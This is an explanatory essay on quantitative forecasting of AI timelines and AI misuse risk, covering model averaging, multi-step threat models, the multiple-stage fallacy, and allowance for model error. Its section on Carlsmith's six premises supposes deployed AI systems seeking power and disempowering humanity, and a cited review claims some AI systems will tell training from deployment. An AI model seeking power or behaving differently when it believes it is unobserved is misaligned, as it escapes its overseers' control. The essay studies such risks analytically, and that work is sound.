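His equation shows why. If AI could automate 20% of research tasks, people could put 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much labour into each remaining task. With α = 0.2, research output would rise by less than 5% (1.25^0.2 = 1.046). Estimates of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect this. Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of between 1 (no change) and 50 a year, depending on which family of AI systems they used.

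Two models could therefore disagree completely about the effects of automation and get almost the same score on data from before 2025. A backtest could still check other parts of the models, such as the growth of computing power. The AI Futures Project can compare its newer model with history from 2012 onwards, but a good match mostly supports the parts that describe processes already under way in those years. The same limit applies to any model of a process that has only just begun, however many parameters the model has.

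Forecasters can test a model by publishing its predictions and waiting for the results. The AI Futures Project adjusted its old and new models to follow the AI 2027 scenario and reported what each implied for the end of 2026. The old model gave an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, and the new one gave about a year. A gap this large should be easy to see, but only if METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

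### Averaging several models

A forecaster who can't tell which model is best can average them. For any set of forecasts, with equal weights:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. The squared error of the averaged forecast is therefore never larger than the models' average squared error, and averaging helps most when the models disagree. In the example from February 2025, averaging the two trends on a logarithmic scale gives about 310 minutes, close to the measured 320. The match was lucky, because the two errors were almost equal and opposite.

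The average of two models' forecasts can be less accurate than the better model alone. Suppose a simple model's date for some milestone is typically off by one year and a complex model's by k years, and that both are right on average. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a typical error of √(1 + k²) / 2 years, which beats the simple model only if k is below √3, or about 1.7. The more correlated the errors are, the more accurate the complex model must be for averaging to help. With a correlation of 0.5, k must be below 1.3, and with a correlation of 0.8 it must be below 1.1.

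Using more models doesn't remove errors that they share. If n models are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then:

typical error of the average = typical error of one model · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four models halves the error if their errors are uncorrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four models reduces the error by only 8%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 11%.

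Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified shared an error. Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curves gave 87% for January 2026, and the median respondent in a survey expected 88% by the end of 2025. The two methods were very different, but both forecasts were too high, so their average of 87.5% was also above the actual 81%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median also combined many opinions, and it was too low.

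The AI Futures Project now combines its forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue in a weighted mixture, with weights that each forecaster chooses. A mixture combines whole probability distributions, so it preserves disagreement that an average date would hide. If one method gives 2029 and another gives 2035, each with a standard deviation of one year, an equally weighted mixture has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 3.2 years. Because 2032 is unlikely under either method, planners would do better to prepare for both 2029 and 2035.

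All three of the project's methods use the same projections of computing power and assume that training data will improve in step with algorithms. If either the projections or the assumption is too optimistic, all three dates and their mixture will be too early. Daniel Kokotajlo also compared the three dates with a fourth, mid-2027 for the automated coder, which he got by slowing the AI 2027 scenario to 75% of its pace. He moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for it. But he had helped write and grade the scenario, so this date is weaker evidence than one from a forecaster with different assumptions.

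## Choosing the steps in a threat model

Forecasters can compare a predicted time horizon or benchmark score with the actual result a year later. Someone modelling a harm that is rare or has never happened usually can't, so they have to build an estimate from the steps that lead to the harm. How they divide up those steps can change the estimate as much as the probabilities they assign.

### From steps to a number

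In the earlier ransom example, a criminal group has to obtain an AI system, bypass its safeguards, find a weakness in a hospital's network, and lock the files. The analyst gives each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, and multiplies:

P(harm) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) · P(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃)

The vertical bar means "given". With probabilities of 90%, 50%, 40% and 70%, an attempt has a 12.6% chance of success. If 20 such groups each make five attempts a year, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $12.6 million a year.

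The group could also get in with a stolen password. Suppose it has a 30% chance of buying one that works. If two independent routes have probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If an analyst treats the password as a substitute for finding a weakness, the probability of that step rises from 40% to 58%, and the total rises to 18%. But a group with a working password doesn't need the AI system, so this route skips the first three steps. The chance of getting into the network is then 43%, and the total is 30%.

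The number of steps also affects the estimate. If each step has an 80% chance of success, an attack with six steps has a 26% chance of succeeding, and one with ten has an 11% chance. If the analyst went from six steps to ten by describing the same attack in more detail, the attack is no harder and the estimate should still be 26%, which requires the ten probabilities to average about 87.5%. An analyst who keeps assigning 80% to each step can make any attack look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

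### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which implies an overall chance of no more than 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

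Arbital lists several errors that can combine in a case like this. People may estimate each stage's probability as it looked at the outset, when they should assume that every earlier stage succeeded. Even those who know this rule find it hard to imagine how much a run of surprises would change their view. People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, and a sceptic has a motive to list more stages. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a convention fight, which never took place because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth.

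A small example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose an analyst thinks a hospital is equally likely to be badly defended or well defended, and that an attacker has a 95% chance of passing each step in the first case and 65% in the second. The average chance for each step is 80%, and multiplying six of these gives 26%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41%. It is higher because an attacker who has passed five steps is probably facing a badly defended hospital, and so has a 91% chance of passing the sixth. The gap is wider with ten steps, where multiplying the averages gives 11% and the correct answer is 31%.

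Silver's case is less clear than it looks. If Trump had a 50% chance at each of the first four stages and a 75% chance of passing both of the last two, his chance at the outset was 4.7%. That is about three times what Silver's method gave, but still low. Arbital accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable at the time.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's model of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that he knew of no other route to revival worth counting. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps succeeding, and that his first version was flawed because it had so many categories labelled "other" that they alone produced a 75% chance of failure.

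Kaufman still defended the method. Businesses often estimate what share of people will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and he said this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that stage, so it gets conditional rates without having to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Analysts of AI misuse rarely have such data.

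A long chain can also be unlikely for a good reason, since an attack that needs ten separate things to go right is harder than one that needs only six of them. The objection applies when the extra steps redescribe the old ones, or when the analyst ignores what success at earlier steps would reveal about later ones. Two disputed examples are weak support for Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use the method, and Kaufman asked his readers for more cases in either direction.

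### How naming more routes raises the answer

Listing more routes to a harm has the opposite effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory:

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

H is the hypothesis, A is the alternative, and s is support, the strength of the evidence a person finds for each. When someone breaks H into parts and considers each one, the total support for H usually rises.

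Suppose an analyst assigns support of 2 to "someone breaks into the hospital's network this year" and 8 to "nobody does", which gives a probability of 20%. Asked separately about fake emails, stolen passwords and faulty software, the analyst might assign support of 1 to each, which raises the total for a break-in to 3 and the probability to 27%. If a colleague lists the hospital's defences instead of the ways in, support for "nobody does" might rise from 8 to 12, and the probability would fall to 14%, even though the hospital is the same in every case.

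People might be treating an item's presence on a list as a hint that it is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no hint about family size, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

An analyst who treats eight routes as independent and gives each a 10% chance of working will calculate a 57% chance that at least one works. If all eight depend on the same unrepaired fault, the true figure is 10%. Compared with calculations that assume independence, correlation makes a set of alternative routes less likely to contain one that works and a chain of steps more likely to succeed.

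Two analysts with the same beliefs could end up far apart, one because they described a single route in great detail and the other because they thought of many routes. (Leaving routes out causes its own error, as experiments with fault trees have found.)

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this kind of reasoning to a harm with no precedent. He divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

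1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
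4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and multiplied them to get about 5% in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised this estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities are enough to do this, because raising the geometric mean of six probabilities from 61% to 68% raises their product from about 5% to about 10%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from 1% or less to about 40%.

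One objection is that the premises are correlated in ways that are hard to allow for. For example, if AI abilities advance quickly, developers have less time to learn how to control AI systems, which makes the third premise more likely. Society also has less time to correct failures, which makes the fifth more likely. Someone who doubts that progress will be fast should therefore raise their estimate for the fifth premise when they assume the third is true, because the third being true is some evidence that progress is faster than they expected.

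Carlsmith discusses this danger and tested for it with a three-premise version. He again got about 5%, so using more premises doesn't seem to have lowered his answer. This is a weak check because he already knew the first result. An estimate of the shorter version by someone who hadn't seen that result would be a stronger check.

Another objection is that catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, safe systems might be only slightly harder to build than dangerous ones, which would make the third premise false, but a careless company might still deploy a dangerous one. How much such cases add to the total depends on how likely catastrophe is when a premise is false. Suppose the third premise has a 60% chance of being true. If catastrophe is a tenth as likely when it is false as when it is true, counting those cases raises a total of 5% to only 5.3%. If catastrophe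 is half as likely, the total rises to 6.7%.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate also excludes other kinds of AI catastrophe. He says he is examining one specific worry among many, so the figure was not meant to cover all existential risk from AI.

Others have divided the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground but, for instance, lists as a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Anyone multiplying probabilities for that list would need new estimates of how likely each claim is, given the ones before it.

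### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime has precedents, so analysts can base some of their numbers on data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published nine models for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They range from fake emails sent by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each multiplies four factors:

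expected yearly harm = attackers · attempts per attacker · chance of success · damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They considered mapping every path through a typical network but rejected this because data are scarce at that level of detail and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

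Analysts split a tactic further only if AI helps differently with its parts, and they combine the parts in one of three ways. Suppose two techniques each have an independent 50% chance of working. If the attacker needs both, the chance of success is 25%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 75%. If the attacker can try only one, it is 50%. An analyst who mistakes the first case for the second triples the estimate, even if the probability for each technique is right.

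The experts gave each step's probability conditional only on the step before it. This is enough if success at one step means that all the earlier steps succeeded too. An expert who forgets that the attacker has already succeeded at the earlier steps, and pictures an average attacker at each step, will make the error that Yudkowsky described.

Murray and colleagues first set a baseline for attackers without useful AI, using crime reports, case studies and expert review. They then asked experts how each factor would change if the attackers' AI system could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. For a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence, then discussed the results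 with the others and estimated again.

There are too few experts to run nine such exercises, so simulated experts provided the estimates for the other models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five different specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

For the ransomware model, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so if two are each 70% lower, the total is about 11 times lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI raises the total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed mostly about quantities, so refining the attack steps would have done little to narrow the range of results.

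The shape of an expert's range can matter as much as the best guess. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 · best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for a ransom payment has a best guess of $2 million and a range of $1 million to $30 million, which gives a mean of $6.5 million. If an estimator keeps the same best guess for attackers with AI but narrows the range to $1 million to $3 million, the mean falls to $2 million. AI then appears to cut the damage by more than two-thirds, even though the best guess did not change. Something similar happened in two of the nine real models, where the AI systems of October 2025 seemed to reduce the total harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrower ranges.

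Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, so an analyst can calculate how much each factor contributes to the uplift. If AI doubles the number of attackers, raises attempts by 20% and raises the chance of success by 50%, the total is 3.6 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, the extra attackers account for 54% of the increase, the higher chance of success for 32%, and the extra attempts for 14%. No single factor contributed most in all nine models.

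Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will let experts see exactly where they disagree, and the ransomware comparison did identify the largest disagreements.

### Multiplying uplift across steps

When direct evidence about a whole attack is missing, an analyst could measure how much AI helps with a typical step and multiply across the steps. A randomised trial in biology offers a rare check on this shortcut. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI systems of mid-2025. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks.

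The table compares the success rates for the separate tasks with the result for the whole sequence. The rates for the second and third tasks follow from the published ratios and differences.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First core task | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| The three rates multiplied | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.62 |
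| Measured for the whole sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks predicts that about one person in the internet group and one or two in the AI group would complete the sequence. The actual numbers were five and four. The trial's rules caused part of the gap, because participants had to succeed at the first task before they could attempt the third. But multiplying the rates without the first task still predicts completion rates of only 2.2% in the internet group and 2.8% in the AI group. People who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at another, which would happen if some were more able or persistent than others.

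Multiplying the uplift ratios for individual tasks can also give the wrong uplift for a sequence. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying this ratio across three such tasks would give an uplift of 1.42³, or about 2.9. But the same statistical model, which allowed for differences in skill between people, estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the core sequence. If everyone who can do the hardest task can also do the others, the uplift for the sequence equals the uplift on the hardest task, however much AI helps with the rest.

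The people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. The exception was the final stage of the second core task, which few people in either group completed. A threat model that counted progress through the stages would therefore have shown uplift at almost every stage, even though slightly fewer people with AI than without it finished the core sequence.

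The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped with the sequence as a whole. The measured ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and three more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.38. The interval narrowly excludes the 2.9 from the shortcut. The AI systems of mid-2025 are also well behind current ones.

The trial was too small because its planners expected far more people to finish. They assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, based on a probability for each task. They allowed for correlation between two of the tasks, which raised the first figure from 13%. Their mistake was in the task probabilities. For the second core task, they assumed a rate of 58.5% without AI, but the actual rate was 18%. A separate panel of specialists and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the whole sequence, which was closer but still much too high.

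Multiplying probabilities therefore does not always give an estimate that is too low. The planners' chain of probabilities gave an estimate about three times too high for the internet group because the planners overestimated how well novices would do at the hard steps.

### When to keep, merge or drop a step

A step belongs in a threat model if failing at it would stop the attack and attackers fail at it fairly often. Murray and colleagues leave out a tactic when they see no clear way that failing at it would stop the attack. They also leave out some attempts to evade detection, because the success probabilities of other steps already account for them. An analyst might still keep a step that attackers nearly always pass if a defender could make it harder, since the model would otherwise leave out the benefit of doing so.

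It is better to merge steps that depend on the same skill or circumstance. The analyst can check for this dependence by asking an expert for the chance of passing both steps. If the expert says 70% for each step but 60% for the pair, the chance of passing the second step after passing the first should be 86% (60% divided by 70%), and the expert gave 70% for the second step without accounting for success on the first. When an attacker uses a tactic several times in one attack, Murray and colleagues ask for a single probability covering all the uses.

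Leaving one near-certain step out of a threat model does little harm, but the errors compound. Omitting one step with a 95% probability makes the overall estimate about 5% too high, while omitting ten makes it 67% too high. To save effort, Murray and colleagues didn't ask experts to re-estimate factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%. This could miss an uplift of at most 1.18 times per factor, or 1.6 times across three.

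An alternative route should have its own branch if it bypasses a step that defenders rely on, as the stolen password does. A route that works only when an existing route works adds nothing to the total probability. Tversky and Koehler found that considering the parts of an event separately inflates judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability, so it should also help to ask how many of 100 attempts would succeed by each route.

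The analyst can then ask someone who hasn't seen the result to estimate the same harm with half as many steps. If the two answers differ by a factor of three, at least one set of conditional probabilities is wrong, and comparing the two estimates stage by stage should show where. When someone has measured the whole sequence, as in the biology trial, the analyst should use that measurement as the total, and the steps then mainly help to show where attempts fail.

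## Allowing for factors the model leaves out

An analyst can only give probabilities to the steps and routes they have listed, and people who look at a list often fail to notice what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways something can fail into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for all other problems.

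One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 imagined cars that wouldn't start belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three branches missing, so they should have put all the cases from those branches under "all other problems". They raised that category by only half as much as needed, and people who weren't mechanics fell much further short.

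Suppose the first group put 40 cars in the three branches and 10 in "all other problems". The second group should then put 50 in "all other problems", but would put only 30 there and spread the other 20 over the branches they could see. Every listed cause would look more common to them than it did to the first group.

The experiment compared two sets of estimates with each other, not with garage records, so it doesn't show which tree gave more accurate answers. Tversky and Koehler's work suggests that people may also give a cause too much weight because it is on the list. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

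Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Each explanation suggests a different precaution. An analyst can ask people to name missing causes before they estimate anything, define the branches more clearly, or consult someone who hasn't seen the list.

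The benchmarks-and-gaps forecast for AI 2027 had a row for anything not listed elsewhere, and that row made up between 9% and 20% of each forecaster's total. The fault-tree experiments suggest that a single such row is more likely to be too small than too large. Adding several can make the combined allowance too large, as Jeff Kaufman found with his cryonics model.

### What a trend already includes

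METR's trend line has no parameter for chip supply, but its slope already includes whatever the growing supply of chips contributed. Leaving chip supply out doesn't bias the forecast as long as supply keeps growing as it did before. A forecaster who raises the trend to allow for that growth would count it twice.

The AI Futures Project corrected a mistake of this kind in August 2026. Its model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI, although AI was already helping somewhat. The model then added that help again in its projections, which made its dates too early.

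An omitted factor causes forecast errors when it stops behaving as it did in the past. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that sudden shifts in the usual level or growth rate of a series cause most of the serious failures in economic forecasting. Suppose an AI ability has been doubling twice a year, and a chip shortage cuts this to 1.4 doublings a year. A forecast from the old trend is then too high by 0.6 doublings after one year and by 1.8 doublings, or a factor of about 3.5, after three.

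After the first year, a forecaster can correct the level by restarting the old trend from the latest measurement, which is one of the remedies Clements and Hendry studied. The forecaster could also replace the old growth rate with the growth over the past year. The table gives the typical error two years later, assuming that each measurement has noise of half a doubling and that the old trend was known exactly.

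| Response after one year | Error if growth slowed | Error if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old trend | 1.8 doublings | 0 |
| Correct the level only | 1.3 doublings | 0.5 doublings |
| Correct the level and the growth rate | 1.8 doublings | 1.8 doublings |

Correcting the level helps even though the forecaster still has the wrong growth rate. Estimating a new rate from two noisy measurements adds enough variance to cancel the benefit. With more data after the shift, the new rate would be worth using.

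None of these responses helps before the shift happens. To judge beforehand how likely a trend is to continue, the AI Futures team uses a rule of thumb that it will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Under one formula that fits this rule, a trend that has lasted t years has a t / (t + s) chance of lasting another s years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 70% chance of lasting three more years, while one that is two and a half years old has a 45% chance. By this rule, forecasters should trust the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 less than the long-run trend, although the rule ignores anything they know about the causes.

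### Adjusting the answer by judgement

Forecasters can also run a model and then change its answer to allow for what it leaves out. Eli Lifland did this with the 33-parameter AI Futures Model and published both sets of dates. With his parameters, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030. His own median in December 2025 was mid-2032, and he moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Counting from the end of 2025, he made the wait about 1.3 times as long at the median and 1.6 times as long at the 90th percentile. (His median has since moved to mid-2030.)

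In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland gave two main reasons for forecasting later dates than the model did. First, the model probably had limitations and mistakes that nobody had found. He had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when the AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030. He was later glad that he had, but wanted a smaller allowance this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. Second, the model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms. He guessed that representing data separately would make the dates a bit later, at least if AI-generated data turned out to be a poor substitute.

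Some evidence suggests that Lifland's first allowance was about the right size. The corrected time-horizon method for AI 2027 gave a median of November 2029, close to the one he had already reached by judgement. But this compares his judgement with a corrected model, and neither date has arrived yet.

Factors a model leaves out can speed up progress as well as delay it. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reported that Lifland's median for the automated coder was 1.5 years later than the model's, while his median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model's progress after the automated coder was too slow because it left out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Applying a general rule that things take longer than expected would have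 moved the model's second date later, which he considered the wrong direction.

Adjustments like these are hard for anyone else to check. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo moved the model's dates back by a year, partly out of caution, and mentioned private information that pointed towards earlier dates. He gave reasons for the direction of his adjustment but no calculation of its size.

A reader can sometimes work out what an adjustment assumes. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another forecaster on the team, thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. His figures are what someone would get by giving the model an 80% chance of being right, and assuming that if it is wrong, the chances are only 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

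0.8 · 70% + 0.2 · 20% = 60%

0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 40% = 80%

Other combinations would give the same totals, so Halstead may have had different assumptions in mind. But writing an adjustment this way gives people something specific to disagree with, such as whether the chance by 2035 should be as low as 40% if the model is wrong.

### Do adjustments make the extra parameters redundant?

Many of a model's parameters may not be worth including if the forecaster is going to move the final date by a year and a half anyway. Suppose the forecaster's adjustment is right on average but typically misses by 1.5 years, and its error is unrelated to the effect of any omitted factor. Leaving out a factor that moves the date by six months then raises the typical error from 1.5 years to only 1.6, while leaving out one that moves it by three years raises the error to 3.4 years.

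By this standard, several additions to the AI 2027 model were redundant, but leaving out the 13-month effect of diminishing returns would have raised the typical error to about 1.9 years. The team's three-parameter uplift model and the full model also give similar dates for the automated coder, which suggests that most of the full model's other parameters add little to that forecast.

Omitted factors can still matter for other questions. The team added training time to its model in August partly to estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the computing power available for AI development. Moving a forecast date back by a year and a half wouldn't show the effect of such a policy.

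When forecasters add a factor to the model, they need to remove it from the adjustment. If the AI Futures team modelled training data separately and Lifland kept his whole adjustment, he would count the delay from data twice. Forecasters can avoid this more easily if they record how much of the adjustment is for each reason. Lifland listed his reasons, but an adjustment for unknown mistakes has no obvious size, so nobody can say exactly how much it should shrink as the model improves.

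Publishing the model's output alongside the adjusted forecast lets people score the two separately. If the adjusted dates are no more accurate than the raw ones over many forecasts, the forecasters should stop adjusting, or at least adjust less. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older model of when companies could afford to train transformative AI, came with a warning that its output was not its authors' overall view.

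### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecaster can make a forecast conditional on an omitted factor staying absent, instead of estimating the factor's effect. The AI Futures Project adopted this approach in August 2026 for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its earlier documents had implied that its forecast dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been leaving them out. The group decided that a forecast of what is technically feasible would be more informative than one that also depended on guesses about how likely various slowdowns were.

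Anyone forecasting what will actually happen still has to account for the factors the model leaves out. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 · 60% + 0.3 · 20% = 48%. Raising the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 50% lowers the overall chance from 56% to 40%.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If the milestone is late, forecasters who didn't define a slowdown in advance can point to some regulation or delay and argue that the condition didn't hold. Even with a clear definition, the scores can mislead if governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose technical progress has a 50% chance of being fast enough to reach the milestone by 2030, and governments intervene in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. Among the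 cases with no intervention, the milestone arrives by 2030 only 31% of the time. Scoring only those cases would make a forecaster who correctly gave 50% for what was technically feasible look too optimistic.

Scenarios go further by describing what happens both with and without the omitted factor. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how AI progress would differ under particular investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, and agreeing in advance on what evidence would make planners reconsider. For instance, they suggest revising the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research.

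Planners still have to choose which scenarios to write, because even five omitted factors, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, more than anyone will plan for. Sarma and colleagues warn against settling on futures that seem comfortable and probable. Scenarios also can't include a factor that nobody has thought of, so the mistake that Fischhoff and colleagues found in the mechanics they studied can also affect the choice of scenarios.

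### Screening factors out by a rule

Nuclear engineers have a more formal way to decide what to leave out of a model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments, NUREG-1855, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about risks missing from a model. It distinguishes risks that analysts knowingly left out from risks that nobody has identified.

Analysts can first drop any known risk that couldn't affect the plant, such as an avalanche where there are no mountains. They can then make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each remaining risk. If even that estimate is too small to matter, they leave the risk out and record why. This takes much less work than modelling every risk in detail.

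The same method would work for the earlier ransom example, in which criminals made 100 attempts a year and the expected harm was $12.6 million. Suppose the analyst agrees in advance to leave out any route that adds less than 1%, or $126,000. Someone then proposes a route that criminals would use in at most one attempt in 1,000. If it always succeeded and did $1 million of damage, it would add $100,000 a year, so the analyst can leave it out. On the same assumptions, a route that criminals might use in one attempt in 50 could add $2 million a year, so it needs a proper estimate.

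Screening assumes that the pessimistic estimate is pessimistic enough, which is harder to guarantee for AI misuse than for a familiar hazard like flooding. An attacker may also switch to a route because defenders have ignored it. Small omissions add up too, so the analyst needs to limit their combined size as well as the size of each one. Leaving out 40 routes that each add 0.8%, for example, could make the total 32% too low.

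Screening rules can't cover risks that nobody has identified. Nuclear regulators partly deal with such risks by requiring safety margins and backup systems, which can help whatever the cause of an accident. In the ransom example, the hospital could keep offline copies of its files, which would limit the damage however the criminals got in.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Model uncertainty matters most when a model gives a very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only if its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

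P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose an analyst calculates that the risk of a disaster is one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The total is:

0.000001 · 0.99 + 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.000101

That is about one in ten thousand, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total. Even if the analyst showed that the modelled risk was one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

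The same allowance hardly affects a moderate estimate. Joseph Carlsmith originally put the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 5%, and the allowance would change that to 4.96%. Allowing for doubt about the model lowers a very high estimate, as Halstead's adjustment did.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations, any of which can fail. The wrong equation in the AI 2027 model's code would probably count as a calculation error, and the model's omission of diminishing returns as a modelling error. If a threat model has a 99% chance of resting on an adequate theory, a 97% chance of being an adequate model given that theory, and a 98% chance of correct calculations, the whole argument has about a 94% chance of being sound.

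Ord and colleagues argue that serious flaws are fairly common. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. They also describe a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists had calculated that the collider's chance of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

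The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the accelerator started running. Their corrected calculation supported the original conclusion that the risk was very low, and gave an even lower limit, below one in a trillion per year.

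### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Analysts rarely have good evidence for either the chance that a model is flawed or the risk if it is. If both are set at 0.1%, the one-in-a-million estimate becomes two in a million, but if both are set at 10%, it becomes about one in a hundred. The second result is about 5,000 times the first, and someone could choose numbers to support almost any conclusion.

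*Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, which is critical of some arguments about catastrophic risk, objects to assigning "nontrivial" probabilities to implausible claims without substantial new evidence. If the harm is large enough, even a 1% chance will dominate a decision. The formula makes it easy to assign such a probability, because a person who can't show how a disaster would happen can still claim a 1% chance that the argument against it is wrong.

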